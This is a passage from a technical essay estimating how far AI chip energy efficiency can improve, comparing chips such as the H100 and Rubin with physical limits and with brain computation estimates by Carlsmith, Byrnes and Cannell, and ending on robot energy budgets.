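| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

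Transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 J

Wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.24² = 5.5 × 10^-17 J

The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 J per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule. This is twice the published mean, and the difference comes from the random sampling. If a draw makes the transistors use ten times as much energy and the wires a tenth as much, the total is five times higher than in the middle case. The average efficiency across draws is therefore lower than the efficiency calculated from average inputs.

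Multiplying the most favourable values for the wires gives 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule, but Ho and colleagues list 1.3 × 10^18. The listed figure is probably a misprint, because they use 10^19 elsewhere in the paper.

### How much headroom is left

Ho and colleagues conclude that there is a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving after a 207-fold gain over the H100. Their limit is for FP4 operations, but the H100 has no FP4 hardware, so they convert the limit to FP16. They assume that energy grows with the square of the bit count, because long multiplication needs four times as many one-bit products when the numbers are twice as long. An FP16 operation then uses 16 times as much energy as an FP4 operation, and the limit becomes 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100.

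Actual chips do not follow the square relationship. Blackwell chips such as the GB200 are rated at four times as many operations in FP4 as in FP16, and Rubin at almost nine times as many. Rubin has its own FP4 rating, so the comparison no longer needs the assumption.

| Chip and format | Rated operations per joule | Estimated limit in that format | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.41 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207 |
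| Rubin, FP16 | 2.22 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 132 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 1.94 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 242 |
| GB300, FP4 | 1.07 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 439 |

Rubin's headroom in FP4 is thus larger than the 207-fold published for the H100, although efficiency rose between 2022 and 2026. Under the squared rule, the H100 would have performed 22.6 trillion FP4 operations per joule, more than Rubin does. The published figure therefore understates how far chips were from the limit in FP4, the format that matters most for AI. If Rubin draws 2,300 W, as Tom's Hardware reported, its headroom in FP4 is about 310-fold.

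All these numbers inherit the factor of five in either direction, so the headroom for Rubin in FP4 could be 50 or 1,200.

### Where a 240-fold gain would come from

Putting present values into the wire formula shows what engineers would have to change. With 3,000 switches per FP4 operation, 240 nanometres of wire each, today's capacitance and 0.7 V, the formula gives 71 femtojoules. Rubin's rating is 52, so the model describes existing chips tolerably well. Moving from these values to the middle of each range would cut the wire energy about 1,300-fold:

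| Change | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer switches per operation | 3,000 | 300 | 10 |
| Lower voltage (squared) | 0.7 V | 0.24 V | 8 |
| Shorter wires | 240 nm | 49 nm | 5 |
| Lower capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F | 3 |

The IEEE roadmap supports little of this headroom before 2037. It projects a voltage of 0.6 V, a transistor spacing that implies 190 nanometres of wire, and no change in capacitance. At 300 switches per operation, those values give about 2.4 × 10^14 operations per joule, only 12 times Rubin's rating. At 3,000 switches, they give about a quarter more than Rubin's rating. Most of the headroom therefore depends on much lower voltages and on removing the overhead around each multiplier, but that overhead lets a chip run many different programs.

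Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that IBM had built a laboratory chip with "sub-1 nanometre" technology, which stacks transistors vertically. IBM says the chip is nearly twice as dense as its 2-nanometre chip of 2021 and up to 70% more energy efficient. The technology could reach the market in about five years. A 1.7-fold gain between laboratory chips five years apart is 11% a year, close to the IEEE's target for transistors. A 207-fold gain would take ten such steps.

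### When growth would reach the limit

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, it uses up the headroom in ln(headroom) ÷ ln(g) years. Counted from the H100 in 2022, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years at Epoch AI's growth rate of 40% a year, and 21 years if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for the period after 2000.

| Starting point | Headroom | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
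|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 207 | 2038 | 2043 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 242 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Rubin, FP4, with the roadmap's 2037 values and 300 switches | 12 | 2034 | 2036 |

An error of one standard deviation changes the figures in the first two rows by only five or six years, because growth is exponential. The choice of growth rate matters more. NVIDIA's FP16 ratings have risen 12% a year since the H100, and at that rate Rubin's 132-fold headroom would last 43 years.

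The last row, which is the most useful for planning, implies that efficiency cannot keep rising 40% a year to 2037 on conventional transistors unless designers cut the overhead per operation well below 300 switches. A 12-fold gain over the 11 years from 2026 is about 26% a year.

### The lower ceiling for real programs

To find an upper limit, Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, but real programs also fetch data from memory. At the estimated limit, one FP4 operation would use about 0.2 femtojoules, while reading one byte from the best stacked memory now uses about 24 picojoules. A program that performs 100 operations for each byte it reads would therefore use 240 femtojoules per operation on memory alone. With today's memory, it would perform only about 4 trillion operations per joule even if its arithmetic reached the limit, which is less than Rubin's rating.

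The gap would remain even if memory wires improved as much as the rest of the chip. With the middle values for capacitance and voltage, moving one bit by a centimetre takes 38 femtojoules, as much energy as 350 complete FP4 operations in the same model. A chip would have to reuse each 4-bit number about 1,400 times per centimetre travelled for arithmetic to use half of the energy.

A model generating one token at a time for one user in FP4 performs four operations per byte of weights. Batching 64 users raises this to 256. A robot rarely has anything to batch, so the 240-fold headroom in arithmetic efficiency would help it little unless designers place memory much closer to the arithmetic units.

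### Dettmers's argument that physics rules out general AI

Tim Dettmers (2025), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made memory the centre of a much broader claim. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, he argues that physical limits will prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do everything humans can, including physical work. Dettmers is an authority on short number formats, and his argument has four steps:

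- Useful computing requires bringing distant data together. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper but do much less for data movement, so a chip can easily have more FLOP/s than its memory can supply.
- Progress in any field needs exponentially more resources for each further linear improvement. Until recently, better GPUs offset this cost for AI.
- GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. The gains since then came from features that a designer can add only once, such as matrix units, stacked memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Improvements at the level of the rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.
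- Developers must therefore pay the exponential cost of larger models in full, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.

The first step agrees with the energy figures above, but Dettmers overstates it when he says that the cost of movement grows with the square of distance. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length. The delay of a plain wire does grow with the square of its length, because its resistance and capacitance both increase with length.

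The slow rise of NVIDIA's FP16 ratings supports Dettmers's claim about one-time features. But memory bandwidth per joule, which he considers the bottleneck, more than doubled from the H100 to Rubin, a larger improvement than his account suggests. He does expect better stacked memory, but he does not count it as a meaningful improvement to GPUs.

The conclusion about general AI does not follow without an estimate of how much computing general AI needs, which the essay does not give. Slow progress would be enough if the requirement were ten times what developers can now afford, but a requirement a million times higher would be out of reach on conventional chips. Dettmers makes a different argument about robots. He thinks that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, that factories already have specialised machines, and that many remaining tasks, such as folding laundry, are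 not worth automating. A more efficient chip would not remove any of these obstacles.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within a week. He also leads work on low-level GPU programs at Together AI, which sells AI computing and software to run it efficiently, so he has a commercial interest. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the physical limits are real but argues that current systems are far from reaching them. Large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Training in FP4 could bring further gains. He adds that today's models were trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest clusters is not yet visible.

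A figure from Meta supports the 20%. Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI training runs in online forums, quotes Meta as saying it achieved 390 TFLOP/s per GPU while training its Llama 4 Behemoth model in FP8. By his account the GPUs were H100s, whose dense FP8 peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s, so utilisation was 20%. Against the chip's FP16 peak, the same speed would be 39% utilisation. Developers who switch to a shorter format without doubling their speed will therefore report lower utilisation, even if training runs no slower than before.

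Better utilisation is also a one-time gain. Raising it from 20% to 60% would triple useful output, equal to a little over three years of growth at 40% a year. The single-digit figures for inference leave more room for improvement in theory, but software can't achieve all of it, because the arithmetic units are idle while they wait for memory. Fu's point and Dettmers's first step both concern these idle circuits, but the two writers disagree about how much of the waiting better software can avoid.

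Dettmers concedes some of this. He writes that better software could let small operators run a model of about 300 billion weights as efficiently as the leading companies run theirs. The two men discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast in January 2026, in the episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* According to the programme's description, both stressed that AI agents are already useful, but they differed on whether hardware limits or unused capacity will shape the next few years.

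On energy efficiency alone, the evidence favours a position between them. Conventional arithmetic can still become substantially more efficient, and better utilisation could perhaps add another factor of three in training. But the gains from shorter number formats are nearly exhausted, as Dettmers says, and the efficiency of memory-bound programs will rise much more slowly than the ratings.

### What the estimate leaves out

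Ho and colleagues limit their estimate to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, discard the energy of each switch, and keep memory separate from arithmetic. Each condition excludes a technology that could in principle exceed 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule:

| Excluded technology | Which cost it avoids | Which costs remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible computing | Heat from discarding charge and information | Slower operation, extra circuits, memory traffic |
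| Analogue computing | Most of the switches in a multiplier | Noise, conversion to and from digital form |
| In-memory computing | Moving weights to the arithmetic unit | Moving all other data, limited capacity |
| Optical links and processors | Charging long wires | Lasers, modulators and light detectors |

They also exclude engineered nanomaterials, such as wires made of carbon nanotubes.

### Reversible computing

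A reversible chip tries to recover the energy of each switch. Charging a wire of capacitance C abruptly through a resistance R wastes ½CV², whatever the resistance. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat is

I²Rt = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

Adiabatic charging reduces the energy lost as heat by charging a circuit slowly. Charging a capacitance C to voltage V through a resistance R with a constant current over time t loses (RC/t)CV². When t is ten times RC, the loss is 0.1 CV², a fifth of the ½CV² lost in abrupt charging, and doubling the time halves it. The chip then has to return the charge to the power supply, which works only if the logic still has the information needed to reverse its steps.

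Keeping that information requires more circuitry. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, lists the overheads as extra working lines, "garbage" outputs that serve only to make the step reversible, and additional operations to clear them afterwards. It also notes that an adiabatic gate that erases information dissipates more energy than the Landauer minimum. The tool estimates the overheads for each circuit and compares them with the energy recovered, since for some circuits the overheads may outweigh the savings.

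The most advanced reversible-computing hardware is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. Before the chip was delivered, Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* described it as a 22-nanometre CMOS chip with deliberately simple logic (shift registers and adders) and a resonator that passes energy back and forth between clock cycles. Vaire predicted from simulations that the chip would recycle half of the energy. Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim, based on early component tests, that the technology could halve the electricity used for many computations. Nobody had independently verified the claim at that time.

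Ice River's measured saving was smaller. In an August test, the chip drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at a data frequency of 500 MHz. If each factor is the energy a conventional circuit uses divided by the energy the chip's circuit uses, the adder used 29% less energy, which matches the Science News figure, and the capacitors used 44% less. Quantum Zeitgeist dates the announcement to March 2025, before the August test, so its details deserve some caution.

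This result is stronger because the resonator that supplies the power is on the same chip as the reversible logic, unlike in earlier demonstrations. An off-chip supply could hide losses that cancel the saving. But the test covers only small circuits and no main memory, and a 30% saving is about what TSMC offers from one new generation of manufacturing. Even without recycling energy, an adder made with a 3-nanometre process would probably use less than Ice River's 22-nanometre one.

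Experts quoted by Science News were encouraged but expected slow progress. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, said Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University pointed out that adiabatic circuits are slow. Designers can pack them more densely because they stay cool, but this raises the cost. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still described Vaire as having a promising component and needing further demonstrators.

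Other recent results are less direct evidence, although some are more impressive:

- *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) compares simulated adiabatic gates with ordinary CMOS, including a 2 × 2-bit multiplier and a 4-bit comparator. With a realistic power supply, the energy of the simplest gate stayed within 2% of the ideal case at 3 GHz, so the supply need not rule out high speeds. The simulations also revealed three kinds of loss that slower charging does not remove, one of which grows with the complexity of the gate.
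- *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) gives a figure of 29/30 for the share of energy recycled from one clock cycle to the next. The remaining thirtieth covers losses in the logic and in the resistors that damp unwanted oscillations, so it is not the power draw of a complete computer.

*Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, published in Sandia News by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argues that gains from conventional designs will soon slow and that going beyond the thermal limits will require reversible computing. This is right about the distant future, but reversible computing would cut only the energy used by logic, which was less than 1% of the total in the earlier example of a model with 7 billion weights.

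### Analogue, in-memory and optical computing

Analogue and in-memory designs aim to reduce the energy used to move data, which is larger than the energy used for arithmetic. In a common design, an array of memory cells stores each weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, so the cell performs a multiplication. The currents from many cells then add up on a shared wire. An array of 256 by 256 cells performs 65,536 multiplications and additions in one step, without moving any weights.

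Precision is the main difficulty for analogue computing. Each extra bit requires halving the noise relative to the signal, which takes about four times the signal energy when the noise is thermal. Analogue computing therefore suits low-precision number formats. The chip must also convert inputs from digital to analogue and results back to digital, and the converters can use more energy than the analogue array, so an efficiency figure for the array alone is a poor guide to the efficiency of the whole processor.

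The second difficulty is capacity. The 7 billion weights take up 28 billion bits in FP4. Storing them next to the arithmetic circuits in ordinary on-chip memory, which uses six transistors per bit, would take 168 billion transistors, about twice as many as an H100 has. Denser memory cells would help, but the chip would still have to move each user's intermediate results, and the energy saved cannot exceed the energy spent moving weights. If moving weights took 90% of the total energy, eliminating it would improve efficiency tenfold.

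Charging a centimetre of on-chip wire at 0.7 V takes about a picojoule per bit, and the energy rises with distance. An optical link avoids this and uses energy mostly to create and detect the light. Optical links therefore help most over long distances, such as between the chips of a rack, and least within an arithmetic unit. Processors that also calculate with light, like analogue electronic ones, need energy to convert signals to and from digital form. A fair comparison with a GPU's rating has to include the power used by the lasers, the converters and the electronic memory that feeds the processor.

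## Comparing chips with the human brain

The human brain does all of a person's intellectual work on about 20 W. That is less than a third of the maximum draw of the smaller Jetson robot module and about a ninetieth of Rubin's rated power. General intelligence is therefore possible at about 20 W, whatever today's chips can achieve.

The human brain's energy efficiency does not prove that a chip could be as efficient. The brain is a network of living cells, so comparing it with a chip in FLOP per joule requires an estimate of how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match it. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

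### Estimating the brain in FLOP/s

Much of the later debate starts from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, for any cognitive task the brain can perform. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a new one, though a better design might need far fewer.

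Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between brain cells. Neurons communicate through electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, much like a weight in an artificial neural network. Carlsmith's shorter summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the arithmetic:

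10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP covers the simplest model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron, and allowing up to 100 leaves room for complications. A computer must also calculate whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which gives the same total range for 10^11 neurons. He guesses that learning fits within the range too, but calls learning one of the largest uncertainties.

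Counting parts can greatly overestimate the computing power of a machine whose workings are unknown. Carlsmith tries the method on NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock rate of about 1 GHz. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s. The method could also underestimate the brain's computing power. Some neural networks that imitate single neurons in detail need so much computing that simulating a whole brain this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

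Another method takes a task that one part of the brain does and a computer can already do, and scales up the computation the computer needs to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies photographs about as accurately as people do, needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that truly human-level performance would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He admits that he largely made up both assumptions.

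A third estimate comes from the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 20 W allows at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, so a computer running on the same power could do at most about 10^21 of them per second. The brain's work could require more operations than this, because a brain could in principle compute while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to work this way, since a single spike in the cortex releases 10 to 100 billion times the thermal energy kT.

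The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged the brain's capacity comparable to a V100's or lower, while the research group AI Impacts estimated a much higher one. Carlsmith did not check either estimate. The table lists his main results. Its retina, visual cortex and communication figures come from Coefficient Giving's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the current copy of his summary.

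| Method | Basis | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals | Spikes through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up the retina | Detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up the retina | Neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up the visual cortex | Image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Landauer limit | 8-bit operations on 20 W | at most about 10^21 |
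| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. He is not a neuroscientist and warns that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures. There is little neuroscientific evidence to check the estimates against. Researchers have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

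### The brain's efficiency in FLOP per joule

Dividing these estimates by 20 W gives the efficiency a computer would need to match the brain on the same power. For 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about 35 times the H100's rating in FP16. The gap was larger when Carlsmith wrote, since the V100 performs about 3.3 × 10^11 operations per joule, or 1/150 of the brain's efficiency by this estimate.

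The last three columns of the next table show the brain's efficiency divided by a chip's rating. A value below 1 means the chip is already more efficient than the brain.

| FLOP/s to match the brain | Operations per joule at 20 W | Brain ÷ H100, FP16 | Brain ÷ Rubin, FP16 | Brain ÷ Rubin, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.026 |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
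| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 | 23 | 2.6 |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | 350 | 230 | 26 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 | 2,300 | 260 |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on which estimate of the brain's computing speed is used. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the 2022 H100 is nearly three times as efficient as the brain. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is slightly more efficient than the ceiling Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips in FP4, 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, so such chips could at best roughly match it.

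Number format matters almost as much, because Carlsmith's estimate does not specify one. Neurons are noisy, which suggests that a computer would not need 16 bits per number to imitate them. If 4 bits are enough, Rubin is within a factor of three of the brain at Carlsmith's central estimate.

However, Rubin's rating covers only the chip at its peak speed, while the brain's 20 W also powers memory, communication and cell maintenance. At 30% utilisation and with Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44 for the site, Rubin would deliver about 2.4 × 10^12 useful FP4 operations per joule, and the brain would be about 21 times as efficient. Counting the whole body's 100 W reduces that ratio to about 4, since the body supplies energy to the brain and cools it, as a building does for a chip.

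### Memory changes the comparison

A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the brain does not have to fetch its weights from elsewhere. In a conventional computer, each spike through a synapse could require reading one weight from main memory. At 4 bits per weight and about 3 pJ per bit, the figure for the newest stacked memory, the energy needed would be:

10^13 spikes per second × 12 pJ = 120 W

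10^15 spikes per second × 12 pJ = 12,000 W

Reading the weights would thus take 6 to 600 times the brain's power, not counting the arithmetic. This assumes that the computer imitates the brain synapse by synapse and reads each weight again for every use. A program that reused weights after reading them, or did the same tasks with fewer weights, would need much less energy.

The Jetson T5000, a computer for robots, has the same imbalance. It is rated at just over 10^15 FLOP/s in dense FP4 on 130 W, about Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But its memory can supply only about 5.5 × 10^11 four-bit weights per second, 18 to 1,800 times fewer than the brain's estimated spikes through synapses per second. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, robots already carry enough peak arithmetic to match a brain, but far too little memory bandwidth to read a weight for every spike through a synapse.

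### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and GPUs, bases a prediction about advanced AI on this difference. He argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency for what it does. He estimates that computing inside its memory gives the brain roughly a 10,000-fold advantage over a computer that moves each weight across the chip for every use.

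*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) quotes Cannell's figures for GPUs of about 2022, which could perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. A brain-like computer would have a ratio near 1 to 1. GPUs make up for their limited memory bandwidth by batching.

One of Cannell's two main conclusions is that AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, should be slower if the brain is already near the physical limit of efficiency, because matching it uses up most of the possible gains. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, engineers who had matched it could keep improving their hardware a millionfold. Cannell suggests that this might take two decades at the current pace, or much less if AI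 systems did the research.

This result depends heavily on which FLOP/s estimate from the table of brain estimates is used. At 10^15, conventional chips could still become about 94 times as efficient as the brain in FP4, which would take about 14 years at Epoch AI's trend of 40% a year. At 10^13, they could become 9,400 times as efficient, and at 10^17 they could not surpass the brain. Cannell's conclusion about takeoff therefore holds at the top of Carlsmith's range but not at the bottom.

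He also expects efficient advanced AI systems to become more like brains, with hardware that keeps memory and computing together. Until then, he estimates, it would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold a network the size of a brain. Those GPUs would have far more computing power than one copy needs, so they could run about 1,000 copies of the same mind at roughly human speed, using about a megawatt. They could not run one copy 1,000 times faster, because the memory could not supply data fast enough.

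### Objections to the physical limit

Some readers who checked Cannell's physics disputed the energy he assigned to wires. He modelled a wire as a row of segments, each about as long as an electron's wavelength at the relevant energy, that dissipate energy when a bit passes. One reader objected that electrons in a metal behave as waves and can travel past many atoms without losing energy. A short wire loses energy mainly when it is charged and discharged, and the amount depends on its shape and voltage.

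Cannell replied that his model predicts a capacitance of about 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, almost exactly that of an ordinary coaxial wire, and that the agreement could hardly be a coincidence. But the model can be accurate for ordinary wires without setting a minimum for all wires. His energy estimate also assumes one volt, and a lower voltage would reduce it.

Another reader pointed to network cables. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link can send data 100 metres over copper with 2 to 5 W at each end. Data travel in both directions at once, so the link uses 2 to 5 pJ per bit per metre. Charging an on-chip wire at 0.7 V takes about 100 pJ per metre, or 20 to 50 times as much. A cable is far too thick to replace the wires in a chip or a brain, but the example shows that on-chip wires are not close to a fixed minimum energy per bit per metre.

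Readers also objected that Cannell linked the size of a brain-like computer to the surface from which it can radiate heat, although a coolant can carry the heat to a much larger surface elsewhere. One reader calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres would remove about 400 megawatts if it warmed from 0°C to 100°C.

The wire objections weaken the claim of a hard physical limit more than they weaken the observation that moving data takes a lot of energy. They dispute Cannell's assumption that this energy use is unavoidable. Byrnes raises a related doubt about the brain. A nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike, although it only moves a bit and erases nothing, which makes it infinitely inefficient by the Landauer standard.

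### Other algorithms and cheap electricity

Even a perfect brain-like computer might be an inefficient way to solve a problem. Neurons are slow, so the brain can perform only a short chain of steps before it must act, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. One critic compared this to a programmer who has two clock cycles to calculate a sine and so must store a huge table of answers. With 200 cycles, the programmer could calculate the answer using almost no memory. Similarly, a fast chip may be able to use long chains of steps that evolution could not. Cannell considers it unlikely that such a method would beat the brain by several orders of magnitude on conventional hardware.

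Other critics accept that the brain is efficient but deny that this matters much. A bird flies more miles per calorie than a plane, but planes dominate long-distance travel because they are fast and fuel is cheap. One commenter put the electricity for a human-level AI at about $2,000 a year, which is small compared with a salary. Cannell agrees that an efficiency gap of 100-fold or 1,000-fold would not prevent human-level AI, and that human labour costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy it uses. He still thinks efficiency will determine when a human-level system becomes cheap enough to change the economy.

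His figures for present hardware, about a kilowatt per copy, support his critics on cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt costs $876 a year. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a Rubin running at its FP4 rating would need about 51 W, or 126 W with the site's overhead, which costs about $110 a year. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the cost rises to about $11,000. These figures assume full utilisation and exclude the price of the chips, but electricity alone would rarely make human-level AI too expensive in a data centre. A robot, however, would have to carry a battery able to supply the 5 kW the chips would need at 10^17 FLOP/s.

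### Byrnes's estimate for a gaming computer

Byrnes argues that human-level AI needs much less hardware than most people think. By this he means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% probability that, once researchers have had a few years to make its software efficient, such a system could run at human speed on a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card.

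Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but uses lower inputs: 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15, a firing rate near the bottom of the range, and one FLOP per spike. He argues that a program written to do what the brain does would need far less computing than a simulation of its neurons, perhaps 100 times less. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but takes far longer if it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Byrnes concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the computing needed. The RTX 4090 reaches 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

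The factor of 100 is the weakest part of this argument, and Byrnes says he offers no justification for it. But his bound doesn't need the full factor. With 10^14 synapses and 0.1 spikes per second, the count gives 10^13 FLOP/s before any reduction, so the bound allows ten FLOP per spike at each synapse. If Byrnes is right, Rubin in FP4 is already about four times as efficient as the brain.

Memory is the harder part of Byrnes's case. He originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 GB, partly by comparison with language models. The graphics card can read that much about 100 times per second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The card could read 100 GB only ten times per second, and the information would not fit into the 16 GB of memory that Byrnes assumed. He still kept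 his main probability estimates, because 100 GB is an upper limit and a person uses only a small part of their memory at any moment.

According to Byrnes, Cannell responded to a draft by arguing that compressing the brain's memory so much would greatly increase the computing needed to use it. Byrnes answers with a rough estimate that the language model GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process and learn from one token, while a tenth of the human cortex would use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. By this estimate, the compact model needs a tenth as much computing. This depends on whether one token is comparable to one thought, which nobody knows how to test. Byrnes lowered his probabilities somewhat after Cannell's criticism.

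### Shulman on human-level work at 20 W

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview, independent researcher Carl Shulman considers what would follow if computers matched the brain's energy efficiency. He estimates that collecting 5% to 10% of the 2 × 10^17 W of sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere would provide about a million watts for each person on Earth. That could run 50,000 human-level AI systems per person at the brain's 20 W each, or 10,000 robots at the human body's 100 W each.

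Shulman values the work of these systems at $100 an hour, the wage of many skilled professionals. A system that works all 8,760 hours of the year would earn $876,000. The 50,000 systems per person would together earn about $44 billion a year, which he rounds up to more than $50 billion. This estimate uses today's wages, which would surely fall if the supply of labour grew so much, so the total measures the amount of work and not the income people would receive.

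The argument does not require computers to match the brain's energy efficiency. If human-level AI takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the same million watts would run about 1,400 systems per person on chips with the H100's FP16 efficiency, before overheads. If it takes 10^17 FLOP/s, they would run about 14. Shulman considers the H100 close to the brain in speed but notes that it has less memory. Like Cannell, he expects that a very large model would need about 1,000 GPUs to hold it, and that those GPUs would run thousands of instances of it at once.

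He recognises that his calculation leaves out software. He says that robots, for instance, are held back mainly by a lack of smart, efficient programs to control them. More efficient chips alone would not provide those programs, though cheaper computing might help researchers find them.

### What FLOP per joule misses about the brain

Present AI models do not compute as brains do, so matching the brain's FLOP/s does not make a computer as capable. A language model with 235 billion weights does at most 4.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, faster than most people talk, it needs 4.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 200 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Such models outperform most people on some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. The gap could mean that the brain estimate is too high or that writing text uses only a small part of what the brain does,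 and FLOP counts cannot show which.

The comparison also leaves out learning. A brain learns on the same 20 W that it uses to think, which comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years, or $350 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An AI model is trained separately, which takes far more computing than running it once. Byrnes calculates that an engineer's brain does about 20 times as much computing in its first 20 years as in one year of work. He cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the corresponding ratio for AI might be several hundred million. A chip that matched the brain's efficiency when running a model could therefore still need far more energy to train the model than a brain needs to learn.

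## How much of a robot's energy goes to computing

A more efficient chip reduces only the energy used by a robot's computer, so its benefit depends on the computer's share of the robot's total energy use. One small humanoid, for which there are separate figures for the computer and the motors, uses about a fifth of its energy for computing during steady walking. The share is probably more than half in ordinary laboratory work, when the robot stands still most of the time.

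### The running-time formula

running time = battery energy ÷ (power for motion and sensors + power for computing)

If a chip did the same computing with no energy at all, the last term would vanish. The running time would then rise by the factor

(motion + computing) ÷ motion

where "motion" includes the sensors. No improvement in chips can lengthen the running time by more than this. A chip that is n times as efficient divides only the computing term by n, so it gains less:

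(motion + computing) ÷ (motion + computing ÷ n)

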